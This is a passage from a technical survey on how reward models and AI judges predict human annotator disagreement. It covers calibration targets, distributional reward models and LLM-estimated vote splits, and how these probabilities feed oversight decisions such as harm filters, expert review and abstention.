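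The scoring may favour systems that predict individuals. The correct answer for each item was the share of each label among the few people who had labelled it, usually four to six, and teams knew who these people were. If those raters were lenient, a system that uses their identities to predict their labels can score better than one that predicts the population split perfectly. On the paraphrase and VariErr NLI datasets, the same four people labelled nearly everything, so there was no wider population to predict. The three systems also used the written explanations that accompanied these labels. If a system had access to the explanations for test items, they may have revealed the labels.

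Combining predictions for individual raters can overstate their agreement. If each of ten raters has a 70% chance of choosing A, predicting A for all ten minimizes the expected error rate, but counting those predictions puts A's share at 100%. Averaging the probabilities would put it at 70%. Ignatev and colleagues set their models to always output the most probable label, and noticed that the models often predicted unanimity on items that had divided people. In one exchange, someone recalls old Indian coins that could once cover a day's living, and another user replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators considered the reply ironic, though the wording doesn't make the irony obvious.

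The same models reproduced individual annotators' scoring habits well. One annotator of the paraphrase data gave scores of 0 far more often than the other three, usually to questions that were unrelated but not contradictory. The models matched this pattern and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely gave that score.

That success depends on having the same person's annotations in the training data. Every annotator in the 2025 test data had also appeared in training, which Leonardelli and colleagues name as a limitation because real applications will probably involve new people. A reward model that has to serve new users needs to be tested on unfamiliar raters, as in Sorensen's study of value profiles, because the competition results don't measure performance on them.

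### When more than one rating is defensible

Every measure so far assumes that the recorded votes fairly represent what raters think. But a rater who finds two answers equally reasonable usually has to pick one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how this affects developers who choose an AI judge by how well it agrees with people. Developers usually collect several human ratings per item, reduce them to a single "gold" label, and pick the judge that best matches the gold labels. The paper proposes instead that raters mark every option they consider reasonable, and it calls the marked options a response set.

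Seven of the ten raters chose A on the parking-fine question, but a forced choice doesn't record whether they would also have accepted B. Perhaps two of them find only A acceptable and five find both responses acceptable but lean towards A, while the other three raters accept only B. Then eight raters would accept B. If all seven find B unacceptable, only three would accept it. The vote is 7–3 in both cases, so more votes of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

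Suppose the first case is true and a developer is comparing two AI judges over many runs. The first judge finds only A acceptable in 20% of runs, only B in 30% and both in 50%, exactly like the raters, but it picks B whenever both are acceptable. It therefore chooses A in 20% of runs, and its total variation distance from the raters' votes is 0.5. The second judge accepts only A in 70% of runs and only B in 30%. Its distance is 0, so a developer who relies on forced choices would select it. But if the judge must decide whether B is good enough to send to a user, the second judge approves B in 30% of runs, while the first approves it in 80%, which is the correct rate.

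Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. In the worst case, the judge selected using forced choices performed 31% worse than the one selected using response sets, in which raters mark every answer they find reasonable. The problem arises when several answers are reasonable and people and language models choose among them differently, so it should be small for questions where raters rarely find more than one answer reasonable.

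A proper scoring rule doesn't help here, because it makes a model predict the forced choices more accurately, including how people break ties. A developer also can't recover response sets from existing preference data, so someone has to ask raters which responses they would accept, as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia. This is necessary at least for the sample of comparisons used to choose the judge.

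## What current reward models and AI judges predict on contested comparisons

A calibrated reward model can still give the same probability to comparisons that divide annotators evenly and comparisons on which they all agree. Zhang and colleagues used the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to test whether reward models distinguish these two kinds of comparison.

### Ordinary reward models and judges

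The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, either on majority labels or on every rater's vote, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They counted a pair as an agreed preference if no rater rejected the majority's choice, and as an agreed tie if most raters saw no winner. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

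| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, agreed preferences | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MultiPref, agreed ties | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2, agreed preferences | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| HelpSteer2, agreed ties | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The models favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, whichever labels they were trained on. Training on all votes lowered their confidence on every kind of pair, including those where nobody voted for the losing response and the correct probability for the winning one was close to 1. Such a model may still be calibrated to single votes, but its probabilities can't match the split of votes on each pair.

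Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between the rewards for two responses identifies pairs on which raters strongly disagree. They used AUROC, the probability that a random contested pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed one, so 0.5 is chance. On MultiPref, AUROC was 0.458 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.438 for the one trained on all votes. On HelpSteer2, the values were 0.482 and 0.489. Two much larger public reward models also did no better than chance on MultiPref, at 0.494 and 0.400.

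Ties may explain why the results fall slightly below chance. A reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's averaged ratings gave an average score gap between responses of 1.57 on agreed preferences, 1.34 on strongly contested pairs and 0.86 on agreed ties. If the agreed pairs in the detection test included ties, which have smaller gaps than contested pairs, the ties would have lowered the AUROC.

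AI judges had the same difficulty. The researchers used a standard judging prompt that allows ties and counted how often the judge named a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All contested pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested pairs | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Zhang and colleagues want judges to call contested pairs ties, which is right only for some purposes. A judge asked which response most people prefer should name a winner when the vote is 7–3. But whatever the judge is for, its verdict on these pairs doesn't show that people disagreed.

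The judge also favored compliance when raters disagreed about whether the assistant should comply with a request or refuse it. It preferred the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. The researchers then searched WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, for the prompts most likely to divide people. Of the top 50, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. In six other cases, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other response in five. A model whose developer deliberately chose a cautious policy would therefore score lower on prompts where people disagree about that policy.

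### Good calibration, but to a recorded winner

Reward models look better calibrated when the test uses a single recorded winner per comparison. *RewardUQ* trained models of various sizes and tested them on RewardBench, where each pair has one designated better response, which stands in for the idealized verdict rather than for a share of votes. The paper plots calibration for two model sizes, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and both had an ECE below 0.1 with every method tested. The smaller model gave most pairs a probability near 0.5 and was slightly overconfident on the rest.

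The methods in *RewardUQ* also estimate model ignorance, for instance from the disagreement among several small reward models that share one language model. Each response gets a range of rewards, and the extremes of the two ranges give bounds on the preference probability. If A's reward is 1.0 ± 0.3 and B's is 0.2 ± 0.3, A's lead lies between 0.2 and 1.4, so the probability is 0.69 with bounds of 0.55 and 0.80. The error of these bounds was below 0.01. This is a weak test by itself because it counts only bounds on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so bounds of 0 and 1 would always pass. The paper therefore ranks methods by how often their ranges for the two responses don't overlap, with credit when the model picks the right winner and a penalty when it picks the wrong one. Narrow bounds show that more training data would change the prediction little, but the raters may still be evenly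 divided.

Thies and colleagues also measured calibration to a recorded verdict. On RewardBench 2, they converted the scores of four responses into the probability that each is the best, by dividing e^r, where r is the response's score, by the sum of e^r over all four. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the top response a probability of 0.61. They left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, which doesn't fit a test with one best answer. They proved that a model can be calibrated about which response is best without being calibrated about pairs, or the other way around. Their results on reward models therefore don't directly measure how reliable a preference probability is.

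Some training choices improve predictions for one target but worsen them for another. Fang and colleagues trained reward models based on a small Llama 3.2 model and scored them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of votes by Chatbot Arena users. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. The last row shows their variance-aware model, which they also trained on coarse quality labels.

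| Training | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 0.209 | 0.236 | 0.169 | 0.267 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.194 | 0.295 | 0.178 | 0.285 |
| With added quality labels | 0.167 | 0.239 | 0.141 | 0.246 |

Models trained on MultiPref's majority labels predicted the benchmark's winners better than models trained on its vote shares, but predicted users' votes much worse. With HelpSteer3, training on vote shares gave better results on both tests, yet both Bradley–Terry models predicted users' votes worse than a constant 0.5 did. The PPE-P scores also include the variance of single votes, so they don't show how close a model's predictions are to the split in votes.

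### Reward models that output a spread

Zhang and colleagues propose a model that, like the one by Fang and colleagues, predicts an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. A rater's opinion is a draw from the corresponding bell curve, so the difference between the rewards of A and B has

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The correlation ρ accounts for the tendency of raters who like response A to also like response B, as happens when the responses are similar. During training, ρ is set in proportion to the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

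Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a vote. The rater calls a tie between −0.5 and 0.5, slightly prefers A between 0.5 and 1.5, and strongly prefers A above 1.5. Negative values work the same way for B. Suppose A leads by 0.5 on average.

| Predicted vote | Standard deviation of the difference 0.5 | Standard deviation of the difference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A strongly preferred | 2% | 31% |
| A slightly preferred | 48% | 19% |
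| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly preferred | 2% | 15% |
| B strongly preferred | 0% | 16% |

Training adjusts each response's mean μ and standard deviation σ until the predicted vote shares come close to the recorded ones. A low value of |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ chosen on separate data, suggests that a pair is contested. This measure identified contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the model predicted preferences about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models. An older version, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, reached AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.573 and predicted preferences much less accurately.

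HelpSteer2 also has separate ratings for each response, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict how raters would spread their scores from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive when it gives both 1 and 5 a substantial probability. This classifier had the highest AUROC on HelpSteer2, 0.648, which means it would still rank an agreed pair as more contested than a contested pair about 35% of the time. AUROC depends only on the order of the pairs, so these results don't show that the predicted shares are accurate either.

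Fang and colleagues showed that a spread learned only from who won each comparison has no fixed scale, because multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same number changes no preference probability. Bradley–Terry models avoid this problem because their noise has a fixed size, and Zhang's cut-offs avoid it too. Votes that record ties carry information about scale. In the right-hand column of the table, doubling both the lead and the standard deviation would leave A's chance of having the higher reward unchanged but cut the predicted share of ties from 19% to 10%.

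For data without such detail, Fang's two coarse quality labels supply the scale. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the low and high thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the rates at which a response passes them. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes the lower threshold only 69% of the time, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

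The proof requires labels that vary as people's opinions do, but in the experiments each response got a single pair of labels from another model. Such labels can help a model learn to judge quality, which may explain the better Brier scores on RewardBench, but they don't reflect disagreement among people. Adding them weakened the strong correlation between the model's averages and standard deviations. The method recovered the true spread in simulations, but the tests on real data didn't compare the predicted spread with the spread of human ratings.

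Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, did make that comparison. A bell curve has one peak, so it fits poorly when half the raters give 0 and half give 4. Their model uses a technique from image generators. In training, it receives a recorded rating with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To score a new response, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in ten steps to produce one possible rating. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have any shape.

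The researchers compared these distributions with the repeated 0-to-4 ratings in HelpSteer2. The baseline predicts the overall frequency of each rating for every response. Lower scores indicate a better match.

| Distance from human ratings | Helpfulness, diffusion | Helpfulness, baseline | Correctness, diffusion | Correctness, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
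| Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Manhattan | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

For helpfulness, the model's predictions were closer than the baseline's to the human ratings on every measure. For correctness, it did worse than the baseline on two of the three measures, so it predicted roughly how high the ratings would be but not how they would spread over the scale. Its predicted distributions had separate peaks for 63% of responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point.

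Some of that false disagreement may reflect the model's ignorance. Training fits one recorded score per response and attribute, so the output also spreads out when similar responses received different scores for reasons the model can't detect. In another of Wang's tests, setting aside the 30% of mathematics problems on which the reward distributions overlapped most raised accuracy at picking a correct answer from 51% to 57%. This fits the explanation, because the spread helped identify the model's errors on questions where human taste plays no part.

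### Asking language models how people would split

A language model can also estimate a split directly if prompted to. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models that answer immediately, the same models told to reason step by step, and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, each paired with a chat model built on the same base. The tasks covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and preferences between chatbot responses from HelpSteer2.

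Stated percentages came closer to the human shares than counts from ten sampled answers in 92.5% of matched comparisons on randomly chosen items, though sampling was better at identifying the majority label. The next table gives the HelpSteer2 results for stated percentages, averaged over model sizes, and for ModernBERT, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on vote shares. The divided pairs are a selected set in which the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters.

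| | Correlation with raters' variance, random pairs | Distance from vote share, random pairs | Distance from vote share, divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 0.143 | 0.254 | 0.272 |
| Chat model, step by step | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| Reasoning model | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.003 | 0.269 | 0.094 |

No method was good at finding the contested comparisons, and the highest correlation for any single model was 0.23. ModernBERT's low error on divided pairs is misleading, because always answering 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points on a set selected for near-even splits. Its correlation on random pairs was almost zero, so it probably predicted close to an even split for everything. The distances on random pairs also include sampling noise, which alone averages 0.17 with five votes on a comparison that divides people 70/30.

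Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning training significantly harms predictions when people strongly disagree, since the reasoning models won only 18% of matched comparisons on divided items. The average results are more mixed. Without examples in the prompt, reasoning models lost to step-by-step chat models on all five datasets but beat chat models that answered immediately on four. With examples, they came last on four. The evidence is clearer that step-by-step reasoning helps chat models and that training on checkable answers doesn't add to this benefit. When the researchers read 40 hate speech and emotion items, they noticed that DeepSeek-R1 usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the labelling instructions in the same way, while the matching chat model considered people's different backgrounds. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may differ for current systems.

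Newer small models had similar trouble with emotions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 answers per text from GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models on 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people using 28 categories. The models' answers had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.45 to 0.59 from the human labels, and the spread of a model's answers correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 with the spread of people's labels. An older RoBERTa model fine-tuned on this dataset did better, with a divergence of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.47, although its lead is inflated if the 2,000 comments include some it had trained on.

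The language models did best on emotions that people express in plain words. For "gratitude", the share of a model's answers choosing that emotion had a correlation of at least 0.59 with the share of people choosing it, for every model. For "approval", the correlation was at most 0.15. Fitting a correction curve for each emotion reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three of the models and increased it for the fourth. Sampling did worse than asking for percentages in Ni's comparison, so these models might have come closer to the human shares if asked to state percentages.

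Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a model to give a confidence that matches how annotators voted. The model outputs a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Training starts with examples, with more weight on the label when annotators agreed and more on the reason when they didn't. Reinforcement learning then rewards good reasons and adds 1 − |f − s|, where f is the probability the answer implies for a label and s is the share of annotators who chose it. If 60% of annotators call a comment offensive and the model outputs "offensive" with 0.8 confidence, this part of the reward is 1 − |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.8.

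Lu and colleagues report that the method kept its accuracy on sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language, came closer to the shares of human annotators choosing each label, and was less overconfident on borderline items. But its reward uses absolute error, which can favour the wrong probability when each item has only a few annotators. *Judging with Confidence* trained judges with a Brier reward, which avoids this problem.

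### Divided raters and undecided raters

Even an exact prediction of the split doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each unsure. If viewers are evenly split on whether a painting makes them feel content or sad, half may feel content and half sad, or every viewer may waver between the two. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, train a model to report which situation applies. For each question, the model lists up to four beliefs, estimates how common each is, and predicts how the people who hold it would choose. The average of these predictions, weighted by how common each belief is, gives the predicted population split.

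During training, each recorded choice counts mainly towards the beliefs most likely to have produced it. If two equally common beliefs lead to the answer "sad" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a vote for "sad" counts 90% towards the first. Training also uses information about the annotators, such as political party or language, but prediction requires only the question.

The method came closer to the human choices than every baseline, both overall and within labelled groups, on all five datasets tested: two sets of opinion surveys, safety ratings of chatbot conversations, emotions evoked by paintings, and ratings of photographs. With a four-billion-parameter model, the divergence from the overall split on US survey questions was 0.020, compared with 0.036 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the safety ratings it was 0.010, compared with 0.021. Improvements within groups reached 44% on text but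 only 12% on images. None of the tasks asked people to choose between two chatbot responses.

These scores can't show whether the listed beliefs are real because, as the paper acknowledges, two different lists can predict the same choices and earn the same score. The researchers therefore built an artificial task in which simulated raters pick an object from a picture by one of four rules, such as choosing the red one. The method sorted the choices by rule almost perfectly. For the rarest rule, its predictions had a divergence of 0.02, compared with 0.36 for fine-tuning on the raters' labels.

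The model described real viewers less accurately. For a painting of a ruined city, it correctly linked awe with Arabic-language annotators, but it predicted that 41% of them would choose awe when 80% did. It also attributed a belief that leads to sadness to 37% of the population, although no annotator had chosen sadness.

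## Which target each oversight decision needs

An exact prediction of how raters would split can still lead to a bad decision, depending on how a developer uses the probability. The case for each target therefore has to be tested on particular decisions.

### Blocking a harmful answer

Suppose a filter has to release or block an answer. Releasing a harmful answer carries a loss of 10, and blocking a harmless one carries a loss of 1. If q is the probability that the answer is harmful, releasing it has an expected loss of 10q and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − q. Blocking has the lower expected loss when 10q is greater than 1 − q, so the filter should block whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

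Suppose the filter sets q to the share of raters who object to an answer. One answer recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and only the 5% of raters who are pharmacists notice. Another answer is correct, but 40% of raters object to its brusque tone.

| Answer | Share who object | Decision based on the split | Actually harmful? | Cost of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 5% | Release | Yes | 10 |
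| Brusque tone | 40% | Block | No | 1 |

The split among raters gives the wrong decision in both cases, and asking more raters wouldn't help. Forecasting a random rater's vote fails too, because the best forecast is the split. The filter should use the probability that informed judges would call the answer harmful, which is close to 1 for the dose and close to 0 for the tone.

The split would work as a target here if the developer asked only pharmacists. But the expert panel would then be a stand-in for the idealized verdict, and the developer would have to know in advance which answers need a pharmacist. The split is easier to defend as the target when the harm is the reaction itself. If a joke humiliates 40% of the people who read it, 0.4 is the probability that a random reader suffers the harm. If the answer goes to one known user, that user's own probability matters more.

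With a fixed threshold, an error in q matters only if it changes the decision. If the true probability of harm is 2% and the filter estimates 8%, it correctly releases the answer. If the true probability is 8% and the filter estimates 10%, it blocks the answer, for an expected loss of 0.92 instead of 0.80. Accurate probabilities near the 9% threshold are therefore more important than a low ECE over all answers.

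Preference comparisons are a poor source of such probabilities. If both responses recommend the wrong dose, the probability that one is better than the other doesn't show whether either is safe. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, show a related problem in a simulation of a robot arm pushing a cube past an object it must not touch. A language model predicted the probabilities of 12 outcomes, and the push went ahead only if the total probability of the hazardous ones was below a threshold. The model was accurate at first. The researchers then gave it Bradley–Terry training on comparisons in which a truthful judge picked the closer of two outcomes to what had happened. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated runs of the situation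 being predicted.

For example, suppose the cube reaches the target half the time and falls off the table half the time, but never stops in between. Truthful comparisons favor the description closer to what happened, so "stopped in between" beats "reached the target" when the cube falls, and beats "fell" when the cube reaches the target. The outcome that never happens therefore wins half its comparisons, as the other two do, and a Bradley–Terry model gives all three a probability of one third.

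In the simulation, the threshold chosen before this training blocked many safe pushes, which lowered utility by about 3 points per decision on a scale where a successful push is worth 100. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss, but that required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. Leaving out physically impossible outcomes reduced the average loss to below 1 point, so the size of the loss depends on the details of the task.

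### Choosing cases for experts

Lail argues that an overseer who can get only a few expert labels would waste some by sending experts the cases where the AI judge's probability is closest to 0.5, because it may already be known that people split evenly on such a case. Lail's method treats the judge's prediction of the split as a certain number of human votes, then adds the real votes. It estimates that number from labels the developer already has.

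The next table counts the prediction as five votes and shows the value of one more label, measured by the expected fall in squared error. Lail's formula for this value is (1 − Σm²)/(n + 1)², where m is the estimated share for each response and n is the total number of votes, including the five for the prediction.

| Judge's prediction | Human votes so far | Estimated split | Entropy | Value of one more label |
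|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | None | 70/30 | 0.61 | 0.0117 |
| 70/30 | 7–3 | 70/30 | 0.61 | 0.0016 |
| 90/10 | None | 90/10 | 0.33 | 0.0050 |

Entropy, which measures total uncertainty, is higher for the comparison with ten votes than for the unlabelled 90/10 comparison. But a vote on the unlabelled comparison is worth about three times as much as another vote on the one with ten.

Lail first tested the method where the truth was known. The judge, a recent language model called GPT-5.6-terra, was given descriptions of 500 biased three-sided dice and predicted how their rolls would be distributed. The estimate of the judge's ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. The judge's stated confidence was useless for choosing cases, because it averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the bias and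 15 when the description was informative enough for almost perfect predictions.

The test on human disagreement used 3,113 ChaosNLI items, each starting with zero to ten labels. Each rule picked 10% of the items for further labelling. The table gives the total reduction in Manhattan distance between the estimated and actual human splits.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most model ignorance | 15.0 |
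| Fewest labels | 14.3 |
| Highest value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing by total uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. Choosing by ignorance removed 83% more error, but picking the items with the fewest labels did about as well (a difference of 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1). The fitted method treated almost every prediction as worth about five votes, so its ranking mostly followed the label counts. Lail's planned main comparison, between the value of one more label and total uncertainty, was inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence for counting labels but only weak evidence for the rest of the method. Higher-order calibration could provide a guarantee for the estimates of ignorance, but it requires repeated votes.

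*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently when choosing what to label. It trains an ensemble of reward models and requests labels for prompts on which the members favour different responses. It discards pairs on which the members' predictions are close to even on average, as "intrinsically ambiguous". The cut-off excludes a pair if every member gives a probability between 0.29 and 0.71, so it would exclude the parking-fine comparison at 0.7. With the same number of labels, language models trained using this method scored higher on another reward model than those trained using three alternatives. But a reward model may also predict 0.5 because it has learned nothing about a pair, and the filter would then discard a pair that would have been useful to label.

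These methods choose labels that improve an estimate of the split or train a reward model. An overseer who wants to catch harmful answers needs a different rule. A judge may already predict exactly that 5% of raters will object to an answer that gives the wrong dose. More labels from the same pool would not improve that estimate, but one pharmacist's review would reverse the decision.

If the expert is always right, checking a case avoids the expected loss from the decision the filter would otherwise make, which is the smaller of 10q and 1 − q. This loss is 0.91 when q is 1/11, 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.1 when q is 0.01. With these losses, the most valuable cases to check are those with about a 9% probability of harm. To find them, the overseer needs probabilities calibrated to expert verdicts.

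### Guarantees of agreement with people

Some methods let an AI judge decline uncertain cases and guarantee a level of agreement with people on the rest. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), the judge uses examples of human preferences to imitate several annotators. Its confidence is the average probability that these simulated annotators give to the answer they favour most. If that confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger and more expensive model. If the strongest model is also unsure, no model judges the case.

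The method uses a set of human-labelled cases to choose the threshold below which the judge declines to decide. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 30 of the 300 cases above a threshold. The observed disagreement rate is 10%, but a 90% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 13%, so a developer who wants 90% agreement must raise the threshold. In a test on votes from Chatbot Arena with a target of 85% agreement, the method judged 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4 had to judge every comparison, it agreed with people 78% of the time.

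Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and average the two probabilities, which reduces the effect of any preference for the first response. They then pick the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate on labelled cases slightly below a set limit. If the limit is 10% and the judge accepts 200 labelled cases, at most 19 may be wrong. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons, judges that answered everything disagreed with people on 22% to 27% of pairs. With a 10% limit, the error rate stayed just below 10%, but the smallest judge accepted only 25% of pairs and the largest 54%.

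The two guarantees differ in strength. The guarantee from Jung and colleagues holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, for the particular threshold a developer ends up with, while the one in *SCOPE* holds on average over possible sets of labelled cases. Both assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones.

Guarantees of agreement with humans also depend on which label counts as the human answer. Jung and colleagues use the majority label when a case has several votes and the single vote when it has only one, as in their Chatbot Arena data. Badshah and colleagues use one recorded label per pair, which is a user's vote on Chatbot Arena and the benchmark's designated winner on RewardBench. Agreement of 90% is much harder to guarantee for single votes. Even a judge that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a random rater 90% of the time only if the majority's share of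 the votes averages at least 90% across the accepted cases.

Neither guarantee would protect anyone from the wrong dose. A judge that calls the answer safe agrees with the majority and with 95% of individual raters, so the case counts as a success. The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted cases, so a judge could meet a 10% limit and still be wrong about every answer on a rare but dangerous subject.

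The cases the judge declines tend to be more contested. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five votes per comparison, an average of 82% of raters took the majority side on declined cases, compared with 90% on accepted ones. Declining such cases makes sense for a developer who wants reliable majority labels, but it doesn't identify the cases where more labels would improve an estimate of the split, because the judge may already predict correctly that people disagree.

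### Declining to take sides

An assistant that should stay neutral on contested questions needs to know how human judgments split on each one. Calibration isn't enough, because it constrains only the average split across questions.

*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use human disagreement to decide when a model should abstain. The researchers trained a classifier on majority labels and a smaller model to predict how a crowd would split. The classifier answers only if its probabilities are close to the predicted split. This rule alone would let the classifier answer when both its probabilities and the predicted split are 50/50, so the researchers also count the classifier's uncertainty against answering.

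For ChaosNLI, the crowd model was trained on about 100 votes per item. No hate speech dataset had enough votes per post, so the researchers trained a separate small model for each of 24 annotators who had labelled more than 2,000 posts, and combined the models' predictions. The baseline abstains whenever the classifier's highest probability is low.

| | Baseline | *Crowd-Calibrator* |
|---|---|---|
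| ChaosNLI, average accuracy over all abstention rates | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| ChaosNLI, share answered at 90% accuracy | 8% | 36% |
| Hate speech, average accuracy over all abstention rates | 0.930 | 0.929 |

The method clearly helped on ChaosNLI, though the test set had only 312 items. On hate speech, it made no difference on the original test set but helped on three unfamiliar datasets. All these scores measure whether the classifier's answers matched a recorded label. They show that the method avoids some errors, but they don't directly measure whether it abstains on questions that divide people.

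An assistant that abstained whenever people disagreed would also refuse to state facts that many people get wrong. The split in human judgments is therefore the right target only for questions without a correct answer, and the developer has to identify those questions separately. For questions that mix facts and values, the relevant split is among people who know the facts.

Small samples make abstention unreliable. If a question divides people evenly, four raters will all agree 12.5% of the time. If 90% of people are on one side, four raters will split two against two about 5% of the time. Checking that the assistant abstains on the right questions therefore requires many votes on each.

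### Training a language model on pooled preferences

When a language model is trained to maximize a reward, which response it should prefer depends only on how the reward ranks the possible responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if every pair is equally common in the data, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by the average share of comparisons they win, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The result holds because the fitted scores reproduce each response's overall share of wins, so a higher score means a higher share.

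The paper's main example is an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from higher-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose the benefits are as follows.

| Response | Benefit to the 80% with higher incomes | Benefit to the 20% with lower incomes | Average benefit | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
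| Mentions the grant | 0 | 20 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Omits the grant | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

If everyone votes for the response that benefits them more, the reward model matches the 80/20 split exactly by scoring the response without the grant ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher, and training teaches the assistant to leave the grant out. The votes would be the same if the grant were worth only 1 to the poorer students, but omitting it would then give the higher average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

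People who barely care may choose almost at random, so the votes carry some information about how much people care. If only 60% of the higher-income students, who make up 80% of voters, picked the omission and all the other students voted for the grant, the omission would get 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the votes and lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this with benefits that range from 0 to 1 and a probability of picking A equal to σ(β × the difference in benefit). When β is 5, someone with the largest possible difference picks the option that benefits them more 99.3% of the time. Even so, at this β, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average benefit.

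For large β, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as the worst case for Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in pairwise votes. The gap can be much larger when training must also keep the language model close to its starting point. The paper proves these results only for worst cases on single prompts, so they don't measure how much benefit current assistants lose.

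Borda count can also depend on which other responses are in the data. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins seven pairwise votes, blue six and green two, so red comes first even though three of the five people rank blue first. Without green, blue would have beaten red by three to two. Everyone ranks green just below red, so it acts as an inferior copy of red. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the rule's known flaws. In training, adding many weak variants of an answer could raise that answer's reward even if nobody's preferences changed.

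Ranking by average benefit isn't always better. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome, and the severity of a harm is hard to measure. But a developer who wants to protect the poorer students needs information that neither the split nor a single vote contains, such as how much each response helps or hurts them. A set of reward functions can preserve the two groups' different rankings, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each group. Training a separate version for each user can predict that user's own votes and avoid the weighting decision, except where a response affects other people.

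### Penalties for uncertain rewards

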